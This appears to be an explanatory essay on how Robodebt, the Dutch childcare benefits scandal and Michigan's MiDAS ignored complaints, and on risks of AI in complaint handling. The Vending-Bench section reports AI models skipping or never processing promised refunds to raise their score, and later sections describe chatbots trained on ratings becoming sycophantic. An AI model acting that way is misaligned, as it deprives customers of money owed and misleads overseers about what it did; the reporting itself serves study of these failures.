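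Tax office records show that a woman earned A$26,000 in a year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. Centrelink asks her to repay A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose another claimant earns A$200 in every second fortnight and doesn't declare it. He owes A$50 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$650 in a year. But his average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so the software finds no debt and he has no reason to complain. Glenn asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and learned that it had never tried to estimate this.

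Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and had staff investigate the 20,000 that looked riskiest, using its legal power to get pay records from employers. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 checks. It saved money by making claimants find the records themselves instead of asking employers. Some of the records were for jobs as far back as 2010, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

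### Complainants who named the fault

Robodebt became fully automated in September 2016. According to an official answer to the Parliament of Australia, the Ombudsman received 331 complaints about its debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The department had sent debt notices to 126,571 people through the new system in 2016, so well under 1% of them complained to the Ombudsman in those months.

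Some complainants worked out what was wrong. Mr S, a casual security guard whose shifts changed every fortnight, told the Ombudsman's office that Centrelink had wrongly averaged his income, and at least three other people in Glenn's report suspected the same. Staff eventually reduced Mr S's debt from A$3,777 to zero. Reassessment cut the combined debt of six of the people in the report from A$20,597 to A$1,717. Glenn chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they can't be used to estimate the average error. But they show that people can understand the reasoning behind a decision and explain exactly what is wrong with it, yet still fail to get the system corrected.

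Ms H's case shows how much work a single correction could take. Her employer's record suggested that she had worked there for the whole of 2010–11, but she had left in November 2010. The department demanded A$5,875. She sent bank statements and her employment contract, and tried to get payslips from the business, which had since changed hands several times. A debt collector asked her to pay immediately. A member of staff then told her that without payslips and a certificate there was nothing she could do. Centrelink had already confirmed her leaving date with the business in December 2010 and had kept this in its records for six years. It cancelled the debt in January 2017.

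The department said complaints came to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. Glenn thought the number was low partly because staff reassessed people's debts without recording that anyone had complained. Ms D said she had asked the complaints service for a review, but the department had no record of a formal complaint. Ms C wrote to a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Apparently nobody treated her email as a complaint either.

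In January 2017 the department analysed its recorded complaints. The main themes were a confusing first letter, uncertainty about what to do next, and calls to the wrong telephone line. The department rewrote the letters, added the right number and made the website easier to use. Complaints therefore helped correct some faults, but none of these themes included the objection that an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

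Glenn's report, published in April 2017, had a similar weakness. It recommended that letters explain averaging and that the department (DHS) help people get evidence. But it also called the debts "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". That standard is very generous, because if a person never answers, the department has only the average, and the debt will match it no matter how wrong the debt is.

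The report also defended the department against critics who said its error rate was about 20%. That was the share of people who got a letter and turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy. Glenn was right that asking for an explanation isn't an error. But the remaining 80% of cases weren't necessarily right, because they included people whose debts shrank, like Ms D's, and people who never saw the letter because it went to an old address.

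In a follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. That may well have been true, since the department had agreed to improve its letters and service. A court case ended the scheme less than a year later.

### Losing single cases and keeping the rule

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, members of its first tier, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average income didn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the people concerned and didn't appeal, but it continued to average other people's incomes. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher tier, where a defeat would have been harder to ignore.

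The same thing nearly happened in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the department recalculated it as zero, which left little for a judge to decide. Her lawyers found another client, Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case, and the court declared that averaging alone could not establish her debt. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme ended in 2020 and had more than 500,000 victims. The statement accuses ministers of ignoring years of warnings from victims, public servants, community groups and lawyers. Those ministers' political opponents led the government that issued it, but the royal commission was also scathing.

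An agency can find it cheaper to concede individual appeals than to defend its rule in court. If it wrongly demands A$2,000 from each of 10,000 people and 200 of them appeal, conceding all 200 appeals costs it A$400,000 and leaves A$19.6 million to collect. If it fights one appeal to a court whose ruling applies to everybody, it could lose the whole A$20 million. This can happen without anyone planning it, because an official who receives an appeal with payslips attached will sensibly correct that debt and move on to the next file.

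The royal commission's report of July 2023 called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in its preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises the commission as finding that people knew from the beginning that the scheme conflicted with social security law. Complainants were therefore trying to tell the government about a problem that parts of it already knew about.

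Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make it harder to overlook individual tribunal rulings against the benefits agency. The commission wanted the agency to identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor to publish such decisions even at the first stage. It also wanted officials to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and a log of what departments tell him. Otherwise, an ombudsman who has to rely on a department's account of its own powers may end up only improving the letters sent under an unlawful scheme.

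In a sealed chapter, the commission referred some individuals for civil or criminal prosecution, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. But a year after the commission reported, Services Australia, the department's successor, was still unlawfully cancelling payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

### A missing €200 and a year of Dutch childcare

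In the Netherlands, the state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, with larger payments to those on lower incomes, and parents pay the rest. The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration pays the money and checks the claims. Under its *all-or-nothing* rule, the office usually took back the entire year's benefit if it found a defect, such as an incomplete parental contribution or a missing signature. The main account of how this rule survived is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

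Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the state pays 90% of it, or €10,800. The mother should pay the other €1,200 but pays only €1,000. If the office based the benefit on the €11,800 the provider received, she would be entitled to €10,620 and would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to repay all €10,800, although the money has already gone to the provider.

The office could also decide that the parent had caused a debt deliberately or through gross negligence. She then lost the right to a repayment plan based on her income and had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which in this example would be €450 a month. If she missed them, the tax administration could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Between 2012 and 2019 it applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. It later checked a sample of the labels and found that 94% didn't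 meet the standards of 2020, because officials had not recorded or explained a good reason or because there was no clear evidence of intent.

The law didn't clearly require all-or-nothing recovery. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could take back everything when a parent had paid no contribution. He advised that it could set a lower benefit instead and should assess each case individually, though he thought the strict reading was arguable. The office chose the strict reading and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, didn't object. Officials then told ministers that the case law left them no choice, although that case law had resulted from the office's decision to adopt the strict reading.

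### Parents treated as a group

In 2013, the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch rent and health benefits using false addresses. The government promised to be tougher on fraud, and the tax administration set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue people who organised fraud, including childcare agencies. If the team suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to all the parents who used it before checking them individually, and those checks were very strict.

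Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach, after the assumption that 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. The inquiry found no figures to support this assumption. In 2015 the officials noted that they should raise the dilemma of the innocent 20% with politicians. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone had acted on it.

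The office also had a financial target. It got €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover this by paying out less in unjustified benefits. Wrongly taking back a family's benefit would count towards the target just as much as catching a fraudster, unless the family won it back.

Separately, a *risk model* chose new applications for staff to check by hand, and staff could ask for more evidence. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018, because one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

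People often describe the scandal as the work of an algorithm, but the parts did different kinds of harm.

| Source of harm | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| The law | Many conditions, large advance payments and no exception for hardship |
| Officials | All-or-nothing recovery, stopping payments to whole groups, and the label of intent or gross negligence |
| The courts | Approval of full recovery until October 2019 |
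| The risk model | Extra checks for some applicants, with nationality as one of the factors |

If the office had only switched off the model, parents at a suspected agency would still have lost their benefits, and parents would still have lost a full year of benefits over a missing signature. The model made some people more likely than others to face these rules. A parent could not notice this because she could see the demand for documents but not who else had received one.

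### Warnings from 2012 to 2017

The table lists some of the warnings that the inquiry found.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | Officials advise against taking back every year's benefit from parents in the Appelbloesem case | They change their advice after the Council of State upholds full recovery |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Parents in that case, and people writing for them, send letters to the social affairs minister | The rule stays |
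| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose taking back only the unpaid contribution | Officials at the social affairs ministry don't want a change |
| March 2017 | The benefits office's legal coordinator recommends compensation in another case, CAF 11 | Managers decide to investigate the parents one by one |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families in CAF 11 | The government treats the case as an exception |

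Parents who objected formally got little help. The office took far too long to answer, and its reviews weren't independent enough of the people who made the original decisions. Its decisions were so unclear that parents often couldn't tell what they needed to correct. Notes from the CAF team suggest that staff thought from the start that the parents were probably dishonest.

Dutch parents who went to court often lost, because the Council of State held that it didn't have to consider whether full recovery was proportionate. An analyst who looked only at appeals would have found that the government usually won, and during a campaign against fraud could easily have taken this as evidence that most of the parents were guilty. But an overturn rate measures how often the reviewer disagrees with the original decision-maker, and here both applied the same harsh rule.

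In March 2017, managers at the Dutch benefits office received an internal memo stating that the office had made mistakes in CAF 11, a case in which investigators and prosecutors had concluded that the childcare agency itself had committed no fraud. Nobody passed the memo to Eric Wiebes, the state secretary responsible for the tax administration. The government later withheld the most important passages from parliament. Members got the full text only in late 2020, after the inquiry read the memo's legal advice aloud at a public hearing.

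The ombudsman's report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), did reach Wiebes. It examined the families' cases together and found that the office had stopped their benefits unlawfully and dealt with their objections much too slowly. The following month, members of parliament asked whether the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. Wiebes replied in writing that there was no sign of it, an answer he later told the inquiry was idiotic.

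His successor, Menno Snel, learned about CAF 11 soon after taking office in October 2017. The office had stopped the benefits of a whole group without looking at individual cases, but officials assured him that it had changed its methods in 2016. They offered apologies to parents who could show that they had been entitled to the money, and left them to request damages individually.

In June 2019, questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the evidence behind CAF 11, which they found insufficient. Snel wanted to compensate the parents, but the government first asked an outside committee for advice, partly because it worried about the cost of setting a precedent. In October the Council of State stopped supporting all-or-nothing recovery. In November the committee found "institutional bias" in CAF 11, and by Christmas Eve 280 of 287 parents had received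 compensation. The government ended the all-or-nothing rule the next day.

In its report, the inquiry blamed parliament, the government, the tax administration and the courts. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") is the report of a later inquiry by the Tweede Kamer (2024) into fraud policy and public services. Compensation can't undo all the harm. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) examines the lasting effects on children whom the authorities removed from affected families, including damage to their relationships with their parents.

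### MiDAS and the claimants who never got the letter

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide who had committed fraud. MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. It compared what people said in their benefit claims with what their employers reported. A mismatch could easily be innocent, but Gray, an advocate for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system quickly turned a mismatch into a finding of fraud, with no human involved. Anyone found to have committed fraud had to pay a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

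As in Australia, some false findings came from averaging income. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and claims $300 a week for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as though he earned $500 every week, including the eight in which he told the agency he had no work. If the agency treats all $2,400 of his benefits as fraud, he owes that plus a $9,600 penalty, or $12,000 before interest.

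Many people couldn't contest the finding because they didn't know about it in time. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in April 2016 the state auditor found the agency had failed to properly notify people accused of fraud in 2014, so they could not appeal on time. MiDAS also reopened claims going back to 2007. Some of these people may have moved since then, and those who had been back at work for years had little reason to expect a letter about unemployment benefits.

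The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. That number alone should have made it suspicious, because a new computer system was a likelier explanation than claimants becoming much less honest in a single year. The agency's revenue from fraud cases also rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. False findings contributed to this increase and made the agency's results look better than they were.

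The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015, after lawsuits and bad publicity. The supplier later said that officials asked about turning the system off only after newspapers had made it a big enough issue. The change didn't correct earlier errors, and Michigan Public (2016) reported in May 2016 that the governor's office believed state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Congressman Sander Levin replied that, according to the US Department of Labor, this limit didn't apply if the state had broken federal rules. The limit is especially harsh on people who didn't appeal sooner because the agency had failed to notify them.

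### What the 93% means

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the old findings the state had reviewed were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) gives the number reviewed as 22,427, so about 20,900 findings were false.

The 93% applies only to cases that the computer decided alone. The agency then looked at roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of these reversals. The error rate was far lower when staff were involved, although they may have seen different kinds of cases. Staff involvement was still a poor safeguard, since the agency reversed nearly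 half of the fraud findings it reviewed.

Later sources give different totals. *Psyche* reports 40,195 fully automated findings, about 85% of them false, which would be roughly 34,000. The University of Michigan (2024) says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The sources evidently count different cases, but all of them report that most of the automated accusations were false.

Appeals had already produced very similar results. In February 2016, the state auditor found that only 8% of claimants' appeals had left the fraud finding intact. In Medicare Advantage, the overturn rate greatly exaggerated the share of refusals that were wrong, because patients and doctors chose their strongest cases to appeal. In Michigan this selection hardly mattered, because almost everybody had a strong case. The auditor couldn't have known this from the appeals alone, but an agency that loses 92%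 of contested fraud cases should immediately check some of the uncontested ones.

In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director to another job. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced the end of the review that August. Claimants had also sued the state for damages and waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan. The university says plaintiffs would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them.

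### Where the complaints stopped

Complaints failed at different steps in the three cases. In Michigan, many people didn't notice the decision in time to contest it, so better notices would have helped most. In Australia, thousands noticed, and some correctly blamed income averaging, but the department often corrected their debts without recording a complaint. When the Ombudsman examined complaints together, he treated them mainly as evidence of poor service. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman had combined the cases of 232 families by 2017 and described what the benefits office had done to them, but ministers and officials treated his findings as applying only to those families.

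Correcting single cases can make a bad system look good. Suppose an agency sends out 1,000 debts, all false. One hundred people dispute theirs, and the agency cancels all 100. The other 900 debts stand only because nobody has examined them, but the agency can truthfully state in its annual report that it changed 10% of debts on review and that 90% stand. A minister who reads the report may conclude that the system is mostly accurate and that the review process works well.

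*Psyche* makes a related argument against relying on individual appeals. People with more money and education are more likely to appeal, so an appeal process can correct the errors in their cases and leave those in everyone else's. The essay proposes a right to a well-designed system, enforced through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. The Australian case supports the use of audits but gives less reason for confidence in ombudsmen, unless they can test decisions themselves and challenge the legal basis of a scheme.

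The essay also cites research going back to the 1950s to argue that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That research concerns algorithms that predict better than people do, so it is a poor guide to a system like MiDAS, which got nine out of ten accusations wrong.

### Complaints from people under suspicion

All three agencies began by suspecting that people had taken money they weren't entitled to. That suspicion makes a complaint much less persuasive. If a Dutch official believes that 80% of the parents in a group are cheating, and honest parents are twice as likely to object as dishonest ones, an objection should raise her estimate that a parent is honest from 20% to only 33%. Her reasoning is correct, but she made up the 80% figure it starts from. If 80% of the parents were actually honest, the same objection would make it 89% likely that the parent was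 honest.

The suspicion is also hard to disprove, because the rules treat missing paperwork as evidence of fraud. A parent with a missing receipt looks like a fraudster, and so does an Australian who can't produce payslips from a company that closed five years ago. Failing to reply seems to confirm the suspicion. The Dutch inquiry concluded that the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes had faded, and that this was one reason ministers, who thought they were hearing about fraud cases, dismissed the warnings.

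Officials could have tested the suspicion with little effort and without waiting for complaints. If somebody at the Michigan agency had picked 20 automated findings at random and telephoned the claimants and their employers, they would probably have found that 18 or 19 were false. In April 2017 Glenn suggested that the Australian department test a large sample of its debts, including those of people who had never answered its letters.

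## AI systems that handle complaints

In all three benefit scandals, people handled the complaints and failed to learn from them. Organisations can now use AI to answer first enquiries, sort and summarise complaints, draft replies or decide the outcome, but each use can lose something the complainant knows.

AI systems that handle complaints can leave a fault undetected even if everything they write is accurate. Suppose a customer types into her bank's chat window, "Why did you refuse my overdraft? You say I missed a payment in March, but your app was down that day." If she is right, the bank may have recorded a missed payment for everyone who tried to pay during the outage. A chatbot might send her a link to the overdraft rules, and the bank would record her message as a question instead of a complaint. If the message reached the complaints team, a program might summarise it as "customer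 disputes missed payment", which omits the outage. Another might draft a letter explaining how missed payments affect overdrafts. A program that decided complaints might find no payment in her record and reject her complaint.

### When a conversation counts as resolved

Companies often judge a customer service chatbot by its *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without staff taking over. The similar *deflection rate* is the share of enquiries that self-service tools keep away from staff. Both measure how much work the chatbot saves, but not whether customers got the right answer.

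For example, a bank's chatbot has 1,000 conversations, and 700 of them end without a member of staff, so its containment rate is 70%. Of those 700 customers, 400 got a correct answer, 150 believed a wrong one, and 150 gave up. The chatbot correctly resolved only 40% of the 1,000 conversations. If the bank made it harder to reach a person, more customers would give up and the containment rate would rise.

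The bank could also count how many customers come back within two weeks with the same problem. That would catch some who gave up, but few who believed a wrong answer. To find the misled customers, someone has to check a random sample of finished conversations against the customers' accounts.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) examined bank chatbots. According to National Law Review, the regulator estimated that 37% of Americans had used a financial institution's chatbot in 2022 and warned of "doom loops", in which a customer keeps getting unhelpful answers and can't reach a person. Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) lists other problems the regulator found, including chatbots' difficulty in recognising disputes. This problem matters most for detecting errors, because a dispute that a chatbot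 treats as a question may never enter the complaint records. The regulator also highlighted a complaint from a consumer who was refinancing a mortgage and couldn't reach a person at Experian, a credit bureau, to find out why it had classed their credit report as frozen.

Chatbots have become much better at understanding people since then, so they should recognise more disputes. But a fluent wrong answer may hide more errors than a useless one, because a customer who finds it convincing may drop her complaint, while one stuck in a loop of unhelpful replies knows that she hasn't got an answer.

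Public bodies can lose complaints in this way even if people make every decision. In January 2026, England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils and care providers, launched an assistant that answers questions and explains how to complain. The ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* says that staff will make every decision about a complaint. That limit is sensible, but the assistant also explains which complaints the ombudsman can consider. If it wrongly told a homeless family that the ombudsman could not consider their case, they might never complain, and staff would never see the case. The announcement says that the ombudsman tested the assistant thoroughly for accuracy, but gives no figures.

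### Sorting complaints and drafting replies

AI could probably help most by sorting complaints. A program could read every complaint and group those that describe the same problem, even if different caseworkers had received them, as in the Dutch city that de Troya and colleagues studied.

A program that sorts complaints into 12 existing categories can miss an unexpected fault, because it can find only patterns that fit those categories. If the program compares the full text of the complaints instead, it could group the bank's customers together because they all mention the outage, even if the bank has no category for outages. It would need the original messages, since a summary may have left out the outage.

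A single accuracy figure can hide this failure. If a bank receives 10,000 complaints and 20 of them concern the outage, a program could misfile all 20 and still be 99.8% accurate. A better test would use old complaints about a fault that was later confirmed, mixed with thousands of others. Testers would record whether the program grouped the relevant complaints together, how many misleading groups it produced, and whether experienced staff did better with the same material.

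Testers would need a less famous fault than Robodebt's income averaging, because a current language model's training data probably include many articles about Robodebt. The model might therefore identify averaging from those articles rather than from the complaints. Robodebt otherwise seems ideal for this test, since the department's own analysis of its complaints missed averaging.

Drafting replies also carries a risk, though it seems a smaller one because staff can correct the drafts. A well-written draft gives a member of staff a reason to think that the bank was right before she has opened the file. Staff who approve dozens of drafts a day could easily accept a wrong one because it comes with an explanation, as people did with AI advice in the experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. An organisation could reduce the risk by having staff reach a decision before they ask for a draft.

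### Meta's account bans

In 2025, many users of Facebook and Instagram said that Meta, which owns both, had wrongly banned them for breaking its rules against child sexual exploitation. They blamed AI for the bans and for the way Meta handled their appeals. Arise News' *Meta AI under fire over vile child exploitation accusations* describes David, a user from Aberdeen who lost his accounts on 4 June. Meta rejected his appeal. Journalists raised his case on 3 July, and within hours Meta restored his account and told him, "We're sorry that we got this wrong."

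Other users have had similar experiences. In August, ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025) reported on a children's gym in California that had lost its accounts, along with the owner's personal account and one for his dog. The owner's appeals failed, but an inquiry from the television station got the accounts restored. A year later, The Next Web (2026) described more such cases from a New York Times investigation. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group, lost her accounts after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

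Users could not tell whether a person or a program had rejected their appeals, and human moderators seem to have made some of the mistakes. Slashdot quotes a BBC report about a man who spent a month appealing. The BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked his case and found against him. At the end of July, Instagram told him that he had done nothing wrong and restored his account. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook too. Another user got her Instagram accounts back and lost one of them again five minutes later.

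These repeated bans suggest that Meta restored the accounts without correcting whatever had flagged them. If so, even successful appeals restored users' access only temporarily and did not improve the system.

Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider one, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. Meta said that both AI and people enforced its rules, and it reversed some bans that reporters had raised with it. More than 36,000 people signed a petition about the bans, though a signature doesn't prove that someone lost an account. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If only 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly banned about 6,350 people, more than enough to account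 for the press reports. The reports are therefore compatible with a fairly accurate system, but they are strong evidence that Meta's appeals process failed people with good cases.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that makes policy recommendations to the company, similarly said in June 2026 that account bans lacked due process and that users got little support with appeals, according to *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026).

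### Reviewers without the evidence

Users in the European Union can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when it handled disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. The Centre has received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, over 5,000 of them within its remit. To review a suspension, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied that post in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

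The centre's reviewers could examine fewer than 150 suspensions across all platforms, and they disagreed with the platform in 35% of them. This figure is an even poorer estimate of the error rate than most overturn rates, because the platforms in effect chose which disputes the reviewers could examine. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post, and others sent only the user's profile description. The centre also excludes hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't have reviewed many of the bans that made the news.

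When a platform sends nothing, the centre usually decides in the user's favour by default. It made 7,378 default decisions, compared with 2,907 after looking at the content. Its overturn rate was 59% among the disputes it reviewed, but would be 88% if it counted default decisions as successful appeals. A default decision shows only that the platform didn't supply the evidence, and the platform doesn't have to follow the decision.

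The disputes were much more informative when other people could see the post. Some charities report hate speech that platforms have left online, and the centre can open the post from a link if the platform doesn't respond. One of these charities, the Slovak group digiQ, mostly submitted posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms hadn't assessed. The reviewers found that 84% of the digiQ posts they examined broke the platforms' rules. DigiQ chose the posts, so this isn't an error rate for Slovak, but it is a very good reason for the platforms to test their Slovak filters.

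Platforms may not carry out the centre's decisions. The centre sent them over 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Meta's earlier record was better, at least on the decisions it responded to. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had implemented about half of those that went against it.

### Refunds in simulated businesses

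An AI system that decides complaints may also have a goal that conflicts with paying the people who complain. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business tasks, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists customers who demand refunds and unreliable suppliers among the simulation's difficulties. The score is the money in the bank at the end, so every refund lowers it.

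Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, had instructions to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a customer who asked for a refund on an out-of-date Snickers. The model agreed, then reasoned that it "could skip the refund entirely, since every dollar matters". It finished with $8,017, well ahead of its rivals.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a competitive version of the vending test. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so a model could treat customers better and make more money.

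Newer models don't always behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by a model released between these two, though that model also ran its business badly. The models may behave differently with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another Anthropic model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation.

A model can break its promises without a profit motive. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, in an earlier trial Claude also promised refunds that it never processed, and told customers it would meet them in a blue blazer and a red tie. That looks more like confusion than greed. In either case, the customer would lose her money, and a company that counted promised refunds as resolved complaints would miss the failure. The company could avoid this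 by comparing the refunds promised in its chat logs with the payments from its bank account.

### Whether AI could talk people out of valid complaints

A customer who never gets her refund still has a reason to complain again, but a persuasive chatbot might convince her that she has nothing to complain about.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus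 to charity.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Models limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. This is worrying for complaints because a chatbot could overwhelm a customer with rules she can't check.

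By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a short-lived effect could still stop a complaint if it lasts until the person misses the deadline or throws away their papers.

None of these experiments involved complaints, and the models could be more or less persuasive with complainants than with the participants. The participants had at most £1 at stake, whereas someone who has lost her benefits has a strong reason to resist persuasion. She also knows her own circumstances, and the models' lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the topic. But their lead was larger among people who disagreed at the start, as a complainant would. The researchers told the models to persuade, which a company might not do.

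Finding out would require an experiment in which researchers know who has a valid complaint. Suppose experts recheck a bank's loan refusals and pick 300 that were wrong and 300 that were correct. The researchers randomly assign 100 applicants from each group to a plain complaint form, 100 to one chatbot and 100 to another. The results below are invented.

| Channel | Wrongly refused people who complain | Correctly refused people who complain | Share of complaints that are valid |
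|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Chatbot A | 38 | 8 | 83% |
| Chatbot B | 20 | 10 | 67% |

Chatbot A mostly spares people from pursuing hopeless complaints. Chatbot B stops half of the valid complaints, but the bank couldn't tell this from the overturn rate. If reviewers judged every complaint correctly, that rate would be the same with B as with the form. If the bank went only by its complaint records, B would look like the best of the three because it produces the fewest complaints.

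A real experiment should also include conversations with staff, since they too can talk customers out of complaining. It should test chatbots with different instructions, such as explaining the customer's rights or keeping complaints down. It should include both refusals that people can check, such as one based on the wrong income, and refusals that they can't, such as one based on an unexplained score. The researchers would have to follow applicants until shortly before the deadline for complaining, then tell those wrongly refused about the error while they could still complain. Asking customers how satisfied they were would not be enough, because someone who wrongly believes that the bank treated her fairly may rate the chatbot highly.

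## Training and managing AI systems by complaint and satisfaction scores

If the bank picked Chatbot B because it drew the fewest complaints, that would be an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Leaving aside complaints about correct decisions,

complaints = errors × chance that an error produces a complaint,

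so an organisation can get fewer complaints by lowering either factor.

Suppose a benefits office's AI system makes 100 errors, all affecting people who complain about one error in ten, so the office gets ten complaints. A new version makes 200 errors, but these affect people who complain about only one in 50, so the office gets four. Complaints have fallen by 60% while errors have doubled. A manager whose bonus depended on complaints would keep the new version, and so would a manager who wanted fewer errors but had only complaint figures.

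Moving errors to people who rarely complain is one of four ways to lower the second factor. The office could also make errors harder to notice, for example with a letter that calls a cut an "adjustment". It could appease people who object, as Meta did when it restored accounts that journalists had asked about, or as officials do when they give way to applicants who might complain. Or it could make complaining harder, for example by taking the telephone number off its website. The office could do any of these things without bad intentions. If it tries 20 versions of a refusal letter and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints, it may end up with the most confusing one.

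Training a chatbot on its users' ratings is the same kind of selection on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot's model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can serve as one reward. A thumbs-down is a simple form of complaint, and a model can avoid it by giving a better answer or one that only looks better to the user.

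### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explain what went wrong with the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them. The update made GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

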